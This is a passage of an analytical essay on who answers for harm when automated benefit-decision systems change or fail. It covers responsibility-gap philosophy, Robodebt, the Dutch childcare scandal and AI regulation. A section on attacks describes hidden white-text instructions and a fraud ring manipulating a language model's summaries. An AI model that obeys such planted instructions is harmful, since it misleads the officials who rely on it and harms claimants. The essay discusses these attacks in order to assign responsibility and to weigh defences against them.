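Spain's Supreme Court ordered much fuller disclosure in September 2025, when it ruled that Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, was entitled to the source code of BOSCO. The program checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had sought the code for years, but the government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts accepted the refusal. BOSCO's eligibility rules are already public, so releasing the code would do little to help applicants cheat. Hackers could search the code for weaknesses, but outside experts could find and report the same ones.

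The BOSCO judgment is a weaker precedent for statistical models. Reading BOSCO's code can reveal a rule that the programmers translated wrongly, but the hardship model's code is only two lines of arithmetic. Without the weights, the cleaner could not use that code to learn why her score rose. Publishing the weights would help her, but it would also help the ring.

Caputo suggests that courts could order confidential disclosure, in which the judge and the challenger's experts see the details but the public does not. DWP's dealings with the IMA show that officials can share classified material without publishing it. An expert might still cost more than the hardship payment is worth. A tribunal could instead order the office to rerun the cleaner's claim three times, once with the old model, once with the old answer about moving, and once with both, while an independent auditor observes. The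 cleaner would receive the three scores but not the model's weights, and the office would have to explain why it had recorded a move that never took place.

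## The argument that nobody is responsible

Even if everyone agreed on what caused the cleaner's refusal, it might still be hard to find anyone who deserves blame for it. The supplier retrained its model in good faith, the office thought its new form was clearer, and the reviewer followed instructions. With some machines, according to a well-known argument, nobody can be responsible for such a result. It comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and runs roughly as follows:

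1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over a machine that keeps changing its own rules while it operates.
3. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

The first premise draws on ordinary practice. A machine's operator answers for the results when it works as its manual describes, because she can learn from the manual what to expect, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor so long that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can truthfully reply that the lift has altered its own parameters since it left the factory. The mistake also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to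 make some errors.

Matthias thinks modern societies cannot do without these machines, and he does not want to ban them. He worries that people will punish manufacturers and operators for things they could not control.

### Which systems the argument fits

The hardship office's original model is not a machine of this kind. Its four parameters stayed the same when the town's largest employer changed its payroll, and anyone could have calculated all eight possible scores before launch. Nobody could predict how many claimants would give each set of answers, but the same is true of a scored paper questionnaire. Few people would say that using a questionnaire leaves nobody responsible.

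The version that retrains every night fits the argument much better. Matthias writes that the programmer of a learning machine hands part of the control to its environment. At the hardship office, that environment is the claimants, the reviewers and even the fraud ring, who together supply the data for the next retraining. A lift has to learn while it is running, but a benefits office can hold back each new version until someone has tested it. If it lets untested versions decide claims, it has given up control it could have kept.

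A language model is harder to classify, because its parameters may stay fixed for months while nobody can predict what it will write. Matthias thinks people lose some control even over a fixed neural network, because they can find out what it has learned only by testing it, but he considers this loss milder than with a network that keeps changing. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no pathologist. Its builders designed it to favor false alarms over missed cancers, and he thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand.

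The manufacturer of the lift says that nobody could have known, while the programmer of the cancer test says that everybody knew. A supplier cannot use both excuses for the same mistake.

### Foreseeing the kind of mistake

The second premise is much less plausible if "foresee" means knowing what kind of mistake a system will make, rather than which mistake it will make next. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a model to a die. The maker can't know the next roll, but chose the number of sides and can calculate the odds of a rare sequence. A fair six-sided die will show the same number five times in a row about once in every 1,300 sets of five rolls. If that sequence hurt people, the maker should have warned them or made a different die. Hilbert argues that someone is responsible if their deliberate choices made a category of harm foreseeable.

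The hardship office had this kind of foresight. In the first month, 200 of the 500 claims the model flagged had nothing wrong with them. The director could have known that the model sometimes mistook honest shift workers for risky claimants, and that more people would wait if the number of such workers grew, though she could not have known that an employer would change its payroll or who would be waiting for money in month six.

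The same applies to New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Farrar (2026) describes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* The chatbot told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that advice, but language models were already notorious for inventing legal rules.

Matthias anticipates the objection and replies that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, that figure does not rule out errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. He is right that we cannot tell from a percentage who is to blame for one long wait. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend.

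A defender of the argument has a better reply, which is that whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described, so each side can choose the description that supports its case. Anyone can foresee that some claimant will be wrongly refused, with or without a computer, and if that were enough, every official would be to blame for every mistake. But if the description has to include the employer and the month, nobody could foresee the harm.

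One response is to ask whether a reasonable person in that job would have taken a precaution against the kind of harm that was foreseeable. An official who can foresee that honest shift workers will make up more of the flags should count each month how many flags were right. Knowing only that something could go wrong doesn't point to any particular precaution. By this standard most drift is foreseeable, though a sudden change that leaves no trace in the office's data may not be.

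Developers can also excuse errors by saying they expected them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that detects skin cancer and was 94 per cent accurate in tests. Its developers can dismiss individual errors as expected. If accuracy falls in use, they can call that a bug, even when the cause was their own negligence or a change in the patients. Whether an expected error is excusable depends partly on who accepted the risk and what they gained from it. A patient in a remote clinic may prefer a test with false alarms to no test, but the 300 shift workers had no say in the risk and got only a delay from it.

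### Going back to the decision to use the system

Someone who cannot control a system may still be responsible for choosing to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system, which then unlawfully kills civilians. The commander can be to blame because the system's unpredictability was a reason not to deploy it. Likewise, a director who lets a model retrain every night without tests cannot defend herself by saying that she did not know what the latest version would do.

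Defenders can answer that the earlier choice may have been reasonable too. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. If the director chose the best system available, tested it and watched the results, then nobody is at fault for her decision either.

Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, are content with that outcome. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they don't want engineers to decide how much risk is tolerable. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' views of what is reasonable. A supplier's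 engineers may know how many honest claimants the hardship office must delay to catch one wrong claim, but that gives them no special authority to judge whether the delay is justified.

A benefits office usually has an alternative. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and the hardship office could stop retraining its model every night. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so keeping the model may be the better choice, but someone still has to make that decision and defend it.

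A more troubling reply is that there may be no suitable person to whom responsibility can be traced. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci require at least one person who understands the system's abilities and limits well enough and realises that others can hold her responsible for what it does. An authority that buys a model its staff don't understand may have no such person. The gap is real, but somebody created it by signing the contract. Cooper and colleagues list government procurers among the people who can be accountable because of their position, even if they did not directly cause the harm. An official needs no special foresight to see that her office should not buy a system that nobody there can check.

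### Answering for a job

The first premise, that responsibility requires control, is also open to doubt. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. Kiener argues that a person must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

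Under this rule, the supplier's engineers, the person who tested the model, the director and the reviewer may all have to answer for the cleaner's refusal. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. This is also a problem, because a victim cannot realistically question everyone, and picking out one person seems arbitrary.

Public office largely solves that problem. The director took a job in which a parliament or an auditor may question her about everything the office does, including decisions she never saw. Choosing her is therefore not arbitrary, and it is fairer than blaming the reviewer because she happened to sign the letter. But the director can give a useful answer only if the supplier tells her what it changed.

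A defender of the gap can object that having to explain oneself is much less than being to blame, and that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that if victims can demand explanations and apologies, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, unless the investigation finds that somebody was at fault. This is convincing for people who took proper care, since blaming them would be a mistake, but less so if offices learn to apologise without investigating. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, people who expect to escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.

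### Too many people rather than none

In the cleaner's case, several people had some control. The supplier chose the training data, the office wrote the form, managers issued the warning about payslips, and the reviewer made the decision. So many people contribute to a computer system that it can be hard to tell which of them is to blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as the problem of many hands, one of four barriers to accountability that Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since applied to machine learning.

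People easily confuse this with Matthias's problem, partly because they call both a "gap". *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that writers use the term both for machines that nobody answers for and for groups that are responsible when none of their members is. Better records will not identify a culprit if nobody could have controlled the system. But when many people each controlled a part, records can show who did what, and a contract can specify in advance who checks what. Cooper and colleagues accordingly see the difficulty of tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that people can address.

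Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical defence of the gap that combines the two problems. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome among individuals:

- Only those who helped to cause it bear any.
- Nobody bears more than they could have predicted.
- At least one of them bears a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

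They prove that no division can meet all four conditions if people and machines influence one another in a loop and the machines are autonomous enough. For a loop of n participants, the threshold is

autonomy > 1 − 1/n

In rough terms, if each participant can carry at most a share of 1 − A of the responsibility when autonomy is A, then n participants can together carry at most n(1 − A). Above the threshold, that total is less than 1, so some responsibility is left over. For one official and one model, the threshold is 0.5.

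Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, which are the degree to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's and the share of its actions that fall outside what the supervisor would approve. The product can exceed 0.5 only if more than half of the machine's actions fall outside that approval, and few benefits offices would come near that level. If the hardship office had such a machine, the obvious person to blame would be whoever kept it running.

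The fourth condition is also questionable. Kiener denies that responsibility is like a pie, where a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. Two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, and after a pure accident there may be no blame to divide. The theorem also does not rule out holding a group jointly responsible, which Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves recommend above the threshold.

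### When somebody attacks the system

A deliberate attack seems to give the office a better excuse than drift does, because the attacker is an obvious culprit. People blame a burglar who climbs in through an open window. The law has its own rules on when a third party's act ends someone else's liability, but whether the person who left the window open is also morally responsible depends largely on what that person was supposed to be doing.

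A householder who leaves her window open mostly risks her own belongings, but a caretaker who leaves one open in a block of flats has failed at his job, which includes preventing burglaries. The benefits office is in the caretaker's position because it looks after public money and other people depend on its decisions. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that the mere presence of other wrongdoers excuses nobody. Neither the caretaker nor the burglar is less at fault because the other also did wrong.

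Hilbert similarly holds that responsibility for prompt injection can shift towards the person who planted the instruction, but that the company remains responsible if its safeguards were inadequate. The word "shift" describes compensation better than blame. If the attacker pays more, the company pays less, but the company was just as careless.

Defenders of the office can reply that attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Even the layered defence that Patil simulated missed more than a quarter of attacks. If every successful attack proved that the safeguards were inadequate, even a careful office would be to blame. This is a good reason to judge the office by its precautions rather than by the outcome. But those precautions include limiting the damage from attacks that get through. If no filter is reliable enough, a reviewer can open the original letter before deciding.

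Blame then depends largely on whether the weakness was known. In May 2026, a Brazilian court fined lawyers for hiding instructions in white text on a white page. If an office starts giving claimants' raw attachments to a language model that December, without removing invisible text or having anyone read the originals, and a fraud ring uses the same trick, the office shares the blame. The office has little more excuse if the ring hides the same kind of instruction somewhere new, because the office knew what to look for.

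Suppose instead that the ring discovers a pattern in a scanned signature that changes the model's summary. No researcher has described the effect, and no ordinary test would have revealed it. The office could foresee that someone would attack it somehow, but this called only for general precautions such as random checks, good records and a person who reads the originals. If the office took those precautions, only the ring is to blame for the first false claims. But if a reviewer then reports the strange summaries and the office does nothing for another two months, the office is to blame for what happens in those months, even though the ring is still the one attacking.

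An attacker is also not to blame for everything an office does in response. The cleaner lost her payment because of the managers' warning about payslips. The ring deserves blame for any forgeries, but the managers chose a defence that harmed honest claimants when their employers didn't answer the phone.

### What is left of the gap

Applied to the hardship office, these arguments leave little room for Matthias's conclusion.

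| Case | Was the kind of harm foreseeable? | Who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: the payroll change delays honest shift workers | Yes, though not its date | Perhaps nobody in the first month, then the director if she ignores the results |
| Feedback loop: the supplier retrains only on claims that staff opened | Yes, before the retraining | Those who chose that data without adding random checks |
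| Known manipulation: hidden text in a letter | Yes | The attacker, and those who left out the obvious precautions |
| Unknown manipulation: the scanned signature | Only in the vaguest sense | The attacker alone, until the office has reason to suspect it |

In the drift case, responsibility depends on how soon the office could have noticed the problem. In the month of the payroll change, the share of correct flags fell from 60 to 39 per cent, far too large a drop to be chance. The director could have seen it as soon as the reviewers finished that month's files. If the change had affected only claims that nobody opened, she might have needed many months to notice it, and she would have had an excuse for longer.

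Philosophers still disagree about whether to call any of this a gap. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts them into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern and those who worry about them. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. That position conflicts with both the view that AI should be halted because of the gap and the hope of bridging it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are at least four gaps, because "responsibility" can mean deserving blame, being able to explain one's reasons to others, an official's duty to explain decisions to the public, or a duty to prevent harm. They add that large bureaucracies can produce such gaps even with machines that don't learn.

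The gap in blame is small and mostly harmless. Nobody is to blame for harm caused by drift before anyone could reasonably have noticed it. When the harm comes from a new attack, at least one person is guilty, although the office may never identify them. A careless official does not escape deserved blame in either case.

The duty to prevent harm is easier to overlook. The supplier may assume that the office checks whether the model treats people fairly, while the office assumes that the supplier does. When the harm is discovered, each can truthfully say that it did not know about it. A conversation before the launch would have closed this gap, even though it looks like the one Matthias describes.

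The gap in explanation is more serious. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, digital systems have moved discretion from caseworkers citizens could meet to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that are not accountable to voters. If the supplier has overwritten the parameters the system used in May, or a firm has withdrawn the language model, even a willing director may be unable to explain why her office refused someone that month. A model's unpredictability does not excuse this, because keeping a copy of the model doesn't require predicting what it will do.

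Compensation does not depend on finding someone to blame. Matthias himself writes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. The shift worker whom the office wrongly refused has a simpler claim, because she was entitled to the payment before anything went wrong and still is, even if nobody is to blame.

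## When a public authority must put a wrong decision right

The shift worker whom the hardship office wrongly refused can ask a tribunal or court to undo the refusal, or she can sue the office for the harm it caused, such as losing her flat while she waited. The change to the system will hardly affect an appeal, but it can determine whether a claim for damages succeeds.

### Undoing a decision and paying for the harm

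A benefits tribunal decides afresh whether a claimant was entitled to the money. In judicial review, a court decides whether the authority acted lawfully. If it did not, the court can annul the decision, and it usually sends the case back to the authority. Neither process normally requires proof that anyone was careless, so the fact that a supplier had just retrained the model explains the mistake but is not a reason to let the decision stand.

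Evidence of a change can even help the claimant. In *Tameside*, a case from the 1970s, a minister ordered an English council to carry out a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils without the teachers' cooperation, but had not found out whether it could. The case is the source of public authorities' duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when an AI system materially influences a decision, this duty should extend to the system's reliability. A director who has seen the share of correct flags fall from 60 to 39 per cent but lets reviewers keep relying on the score would then be in much the same position as the minister.

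Only a serious failure would breach the duty, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate because officials need to know more about a system the more they rely on it. The strictness of the test matters for the hardship office because stronger protections do not cover it. Since February 2026, UK data protection law has let people obtain human intervention and contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Those rights do not apply once an official is meaningfully involved, even if a model chose the file.

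Damages are harder to get. English courts do not award them merely because a decision was unlawful. The claimant must prove a recognised wrong, such as a breach of human rights, negligence, or misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires an official who knew that the act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or was reckless about both. Negligence claims often fail because an authority running a statutory scheme may owe individual claimants no duty of care. In the United States, governments are immune unless they have waived their immunity or a court allows a claim despite it, as Michigan's supreme court did in 2022 in a case about the state's automated fraud accusations. In France, by contrast, an unlawful decision generally counts as a fault in itself, so the claimant has to prove only the loss and that the decision caused it.

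In a negligence claim, the date of the change can decide the outcome. The office might escape liability for the month when the employer changed its payroll, but not for month eight, because by then the director had been receiving bad figures since month six.

The change can also affect whether the unlawful decision caused the claimant's loss. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Home Office had detained foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. The UK Supreme Court held the detention unlawful but awarded damages of only £1, because the Home Office would have detained the men lawfully under the published policy. A claimant refused after an unlawful update could likewise receive only nominal damages if the old version would have led to a lawful refusal. The same argument can occasionally defeat a judicial review, since courts in England and Wales must generally refuse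 a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct.

### Two sisters with the same claim

Suppose two sisters live together and do the same shift work. Neither has moved recently or has an earlier error on file. One claims in May, scores 0.27 and gets her money that day. The other claims in June, after retraining has raised the weight on irregular income from 2 to 4. She scores 0.73, and a reviewer refuses her claim.

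She can fairly complain that the office has treated like cases differently, but in English law that complaint is weak on its own. In *Gallaher* (2018), the competition authority had mistakenly promised one company a repayment, and others wanted the same. The Supreme Court held that equal treatment is not a separate rule of administrative law and that the authority did not have to repeat its mistake. This is sensible, because an office that had to repeat its mistakes could not correct a model. But the office still needs a rational basis for treating the sisters differently. New evidence that irregular incomes had become riskier could justify a check in June, but the supplier's retraining of the model could not justify it by itself.

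Data drift causes a different kind of unfairness. An unchanged model gives identical answers the same score in any month, so drift alone would not give the sisters different scores. But equal treatment also means distinguishing people whose situations differ, and after the payroll change the office treated 300 mostly honest employees like a group in which most claims had been wrong. A feedback loop, by contrast, makes two people in the same situation look different on paper.

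The reasons an office gives for a refusal may also fail to explain why it treated similar claimants differently. The June sister's refusal letter might state that her payslips do not prove hardship, which is a reason for refusing her. But her sister's payslips were no better, and the outcomes differed because nobody read them in May. To explain the difference, the office would have to tell the June sister why it now checks people like her, and an appeal about entitlement rarely reaches that question. A claimant whom the office checks and then pays late is even less likely to get an explanation, because she has no refusal to appeal against.

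Suppose the office's website states that staff check claims with at least two risk factors. Since the retraining, one factor has been enough to prompt a check, so the website is wrong even though no official decided to change the policy. English authorities must follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. A duty to give notice of significant updates, like the one Caputo proposes for US agencies, would probably have exposed the mismatch. But an authority that publishes nothing about how it selects claims has no published policy to breach, so strict enforcement of published policies could encourage secrecy.

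The fourth principle is that an authority must exercise its own discretion. If reviewers always follow the score, the supplier in effect makes the decisions, and every update can change the office's policy without any official choosing the new policy. The French limit on self-revising algorithms addresses this problem, though only for fully automated decisions.

Courts may doubt that an automated output is a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, but a majority of the Federal Court held that the letter did not bind the tax authority, because no official had decided to waive the interest. On that reasoning, the sister whom the office paid automatically in May might have no decision to rely on if the office later asked for the money back.

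### Robodebt: unlawful from the first day

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme started from annual income recorded by the tax office. If that figure did not match what people had reported and they could not explain the gap, the scheme spread the income evenly over the period it covered. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lived on benefits for six months, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Unless they could find old payslips, they received a bill, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

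This rule stayed the same throughout, and the demands based on it were unlawful from the start, because an average cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight unless the pay was steady. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled against debts based on averages. The government accepted each ruling without appealing but kept sending bills to everyone else. In November 2019 it conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid.

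By June 2021, when the court approved a settlement with the victims, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It cancelled the debts, refunded the money and agreed to pay another A$112 million, essentially because it had kept people's money for so long.

The debts had no legal basis, so they had to be refunded without anyone proving fault. Fault did matter to compensation for distress, and in 2021 the judge saw too little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In July 2023, a royal commission's report revealed far more about what they had been told. The victims went back to court alleging misfeasance in public office, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's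 approval. Shared equally among 433,000 people, that would be about A$1,100 each. The settlement is not a finding of guilt, but it was more than four times the size of the earlier A$112 million one, and the main difference between the two was the evidence of what officials knew.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. It demanded that they repay everything, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

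Much of the harm came from the law and how officials and judges read it. The law had no hardship clause, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small mistake. A parent who had received €9,000 but failed to prove that she had paid €300 of her own towards the childcare might have to repay the full €9,000. About 8,000 parents suffered from this strictness. Officials also labelled some parents as acting deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. A 2016 internal memo recommended this label for anyone who owed more than €3,000, though a minister later could not establish whether staff had followed it.

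A special anti-fraud team pursued whole childminding agencies and their clients. In 2014, it classed 317 clients of one Eindhoven agency as fraudsters, although visits to childminders had found no evidence of fraud. Almost all of these parents had dual nationality. The team often assumed, without supporting figures, that 80 per cent of an agency's clients were guilty. By one estimate, about 2,200 families became victims of this approach. The authority referred only 200 people to prosecutors, who obtained 15 convictions and eight settlements.

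The tax authority also had a learning model, which from 2013 gave applications a risk score based on patterns in earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International warned that the model could create a discriminatory feedback loop, but the documents contain much stronger evidence that the model used nationality than that its scores changed from year to year.

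The model cannot have caused the accusations made before 2013, or those against the clients of the Eindhoven agency, where the investigation began with suspicions passed on by local government. It may well have selected many of the other parents, but selection led to ruin only because of what officials did next. If the authority had kept the model and reclaimed only the missing €300, foreign parents would still have suffered discrimination, but far fewer families would have fallen into serious debt. If it had dropped the model and kept the rule, a different group of parents would have been ruined. The model therefore probably affected who was harmed more than how badly, but nobody can reliably put a percentage on its share of the harm.

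The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. It had recognised roughly 40,000 by 2025, so the minimum payments come to about €1.2 billion, not counting cancelled debts, payments to the children or compensation for larger losses.

### Does change create a new problem?

Robodebt used a fixed formula and affected about ten times as many people as the Dutch scandal. Officials in both countries received internal legal warnings and carried on. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, reported in 2017 that the treatment of parents was wrong. Most of the harm in both cases came from harsh rules, ignored warnings and claimants' inability to defend themselves, so the cases give little support to the idea that changing systems are uniquely dangerous.

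When a system changes after deployment, its faults are harder to find and the decisions they affected are harder to identify. Robodebt's fault could be found before launch, and a lawyer did find it, but a fault that first appears six months after launch can be found only if the authority keeps checking. Every Robodebt bill based on averaging was wrong for the same reason, whatever its date, so the government could search its records for those bills and send refunds without waiting for people to apply. Dutch officials had to work out what had happened to each family, and many parents waited years. A hardship office that cannot tell which version handled which claim would be in a similar position.

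### Finding people who never appealed

Suppose the office's language model leaves evidence out of its summaries for six months. In that time, reviewers refuse 1,800 claims, 240 of them wrongly. If one in 20 of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins, the office corrects 12 decisions and the other 228 people get nothing. Each of the 12 wrong decisions looks like an isolated mistake unless somebody compares the appeals.

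Reopening all 1,800 files at 30 minutes each would take 900 hours, and the reviewers have only 250 hours a month for all their work. If the office has kept the old version and the original letters, it could summarise every file again and reread only those where the two summaries differ in substance. If 400 do, rereading them would take 200 hours and uncover perhaps 200 of the 240 wrong refusals. To reach the other 40, the office should also write to everyone it refused in those months, explain the fault and offer a fresh decision, even if the normal time limit for an appeal has passed.

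The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, reports in its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) that internal reviews by public bodies decide far more social security claims than courts and tribunals do, and that the success rate on appeal is still very high in some areas. That is a good reason to look for similar errors in decisions that nobody challenged, although errors are not necessarily as common there, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The Commission had planned to study how internal reviews could learn from appeals and cope with more automation, but that project is on hold.

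The law can also limit how far back a correction goes. Under a rule in the UK's Social Security Act 1998, when a court finds that the benefits department has misread the law, other claimants can generally have their payments corrected only from the date of the ruling. This limits the cost to taxpayers, but people who did not know they could appeal lose the money they were underpaid before then. The rule concerns mistakes of law, so it should not prevent the hardship office from correcting a summary that left out an eviction notice.

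The office eventually paid most of the 300 shift workers, but late, so their cases have no decision to reopen. It could send each of them a small fixed sum for the delay, which would cost less than investigating how the delay affected every household. The faulty version will also have approved some claims that the office should have refused. Unless the claimant lied, the office has a strong case for not reclaiming the money, since demanding it back from poor people who trusted its decision would harm more people.

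### Duties to keep checking

The sooner an authority notices a fault, the fewer decisions it has to reopen. In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, giving federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees them. Agencies must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists safeguards that include testing before launch, monitoring for harm, staff training and a consistent way to appeal. Agencies can waive a requirement but must disclose the waiver publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Caputo cites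 a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445, about one in eight, as high-impact.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline of 3 April 2026 and found very uneven results:

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Information on safeguards for 90 high-impact uses; four others withdrawn or moved back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | All safeguards in place; one high-impact use |
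| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use, but monitoring plans unfinished and no independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use relabelled as not high-impact; another still short of the requirements |
| Energy | Two high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

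Relabelling can be legitimate. Energy's two uses were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But it could become one if staff began using it to draft refusals, and an agency that had settled the label at launch might not notice. The hardship office's risk score is the only basis for making a claimant wait, though the office could argue that the score is not a principal basis for any refusal because it only selects files.

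The memorandum exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out. This makes experiments easier, but authorities know least about how a system will behave during its pilot. Even Amsterdam's short pilot of Smart Check exposed applicants to real investigations.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels, and publish the result. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must monitor outcomes continuously and revise the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

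That last duty suits updates better than the American classification does, because a change in the system is a reason to reassess it. It would not help with the payroll change, which altered neither the functions nor the scope of the hardship office's system and could be caught only by monitoring outcomes. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a critique of New Zealand's approach, credits Canada with completing four reviews of its directive, two of them since the release of ChatGPT. Keeping the directive up to date is worthwhile, but it does not show that departments follow it.

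Stopping a faulty system does not help the people it has already harmed. An authority that discovers in June that its model has been wrong since January could satisfy a duty to switch it off and still leave five months of refusals in place. A monitoring duty would be much more useful if the authority also had to identify the affected decisions and contact the people concerned when it found a fault.

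### Two reviews of the law

Courts have had few chances to develop rules for these systems. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* counted 55 tools in UK public administration as of 2025 and warned that a lack of judicial scrutiny could let unlawful practices develop.

The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a review of automated decisions in the public sector, which it calls arguably the "most significant current challenge in public law". The Commission considers judicial review poorly suited to such decisions, and notes that nobody has settled whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function. It plans to identify the main systems and legal obstacles before working with individual departments. It may recommend a general legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments,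 or only a guide to good practice. Its *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the review among 20 projects under way in April 2026, but the annual report's table of public law projects omits it, so the work is probably at an early stage.

New Zealand's justice minister asked for a similar review in April 2026. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) gives two reasons for the review. Without a clear framework, some agencies expose the state to liability, while others are so cautious that they avoid useful systems. The terms of reference cover software that scores or filters cases for an official as well as software that decides them, so they would include a model like the hardship office's. The review will consider whether agencies need specific legal authority to use such systems, but it will not rule on particular ones.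 The Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants faster action. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, its September 2026 report, describes the UK's current law as patchy and confused, and warns that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. It also objects that powerful technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. A hardship office that has to reopen 1,800 files because its supplier changed a language model would want to know whether it can recover the cost from the supplier.

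## What suppliers owe when their system changes

Whether the hardship office can recover the cost of reopening those 1,800 files depends mainly on its contract with the supplier. The EU's AI Act also makes suppliers answer to regulators for how a high-risk system behaves after release, and EU product liability law makes them compensate some of the people whom a defective system injures. Neither law does much for a claimant whose only loss is the payment she should have received.

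### Duties after release under the AI Act

The supplier is normally the provider and the office the deployer, unless the office has substantially modified the system. In the 2024 text of the Act, their duties on later change divide roughly like this:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | Design a learning system to avoid or reduce them, and mitigate the rest | Keep the input data it controls relevant and representative |
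| Manipulation and poisoning | Build in measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks | Follow the instructions for use |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | Watch the system, inform the provider, and suspend use if there is a risk |
| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the regulator | Tell the provider at once, then the regulator |

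Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after release. It clearly applies to a hardship model that retrains every night on the files staff opened. It does not obviously apply to the original model, which did not learn after release but gave a settled shift worker a higher score because an old check had left an error on her file. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A supplier that retrains only once a year would therefore still have to ask how the office chose which claims to open.

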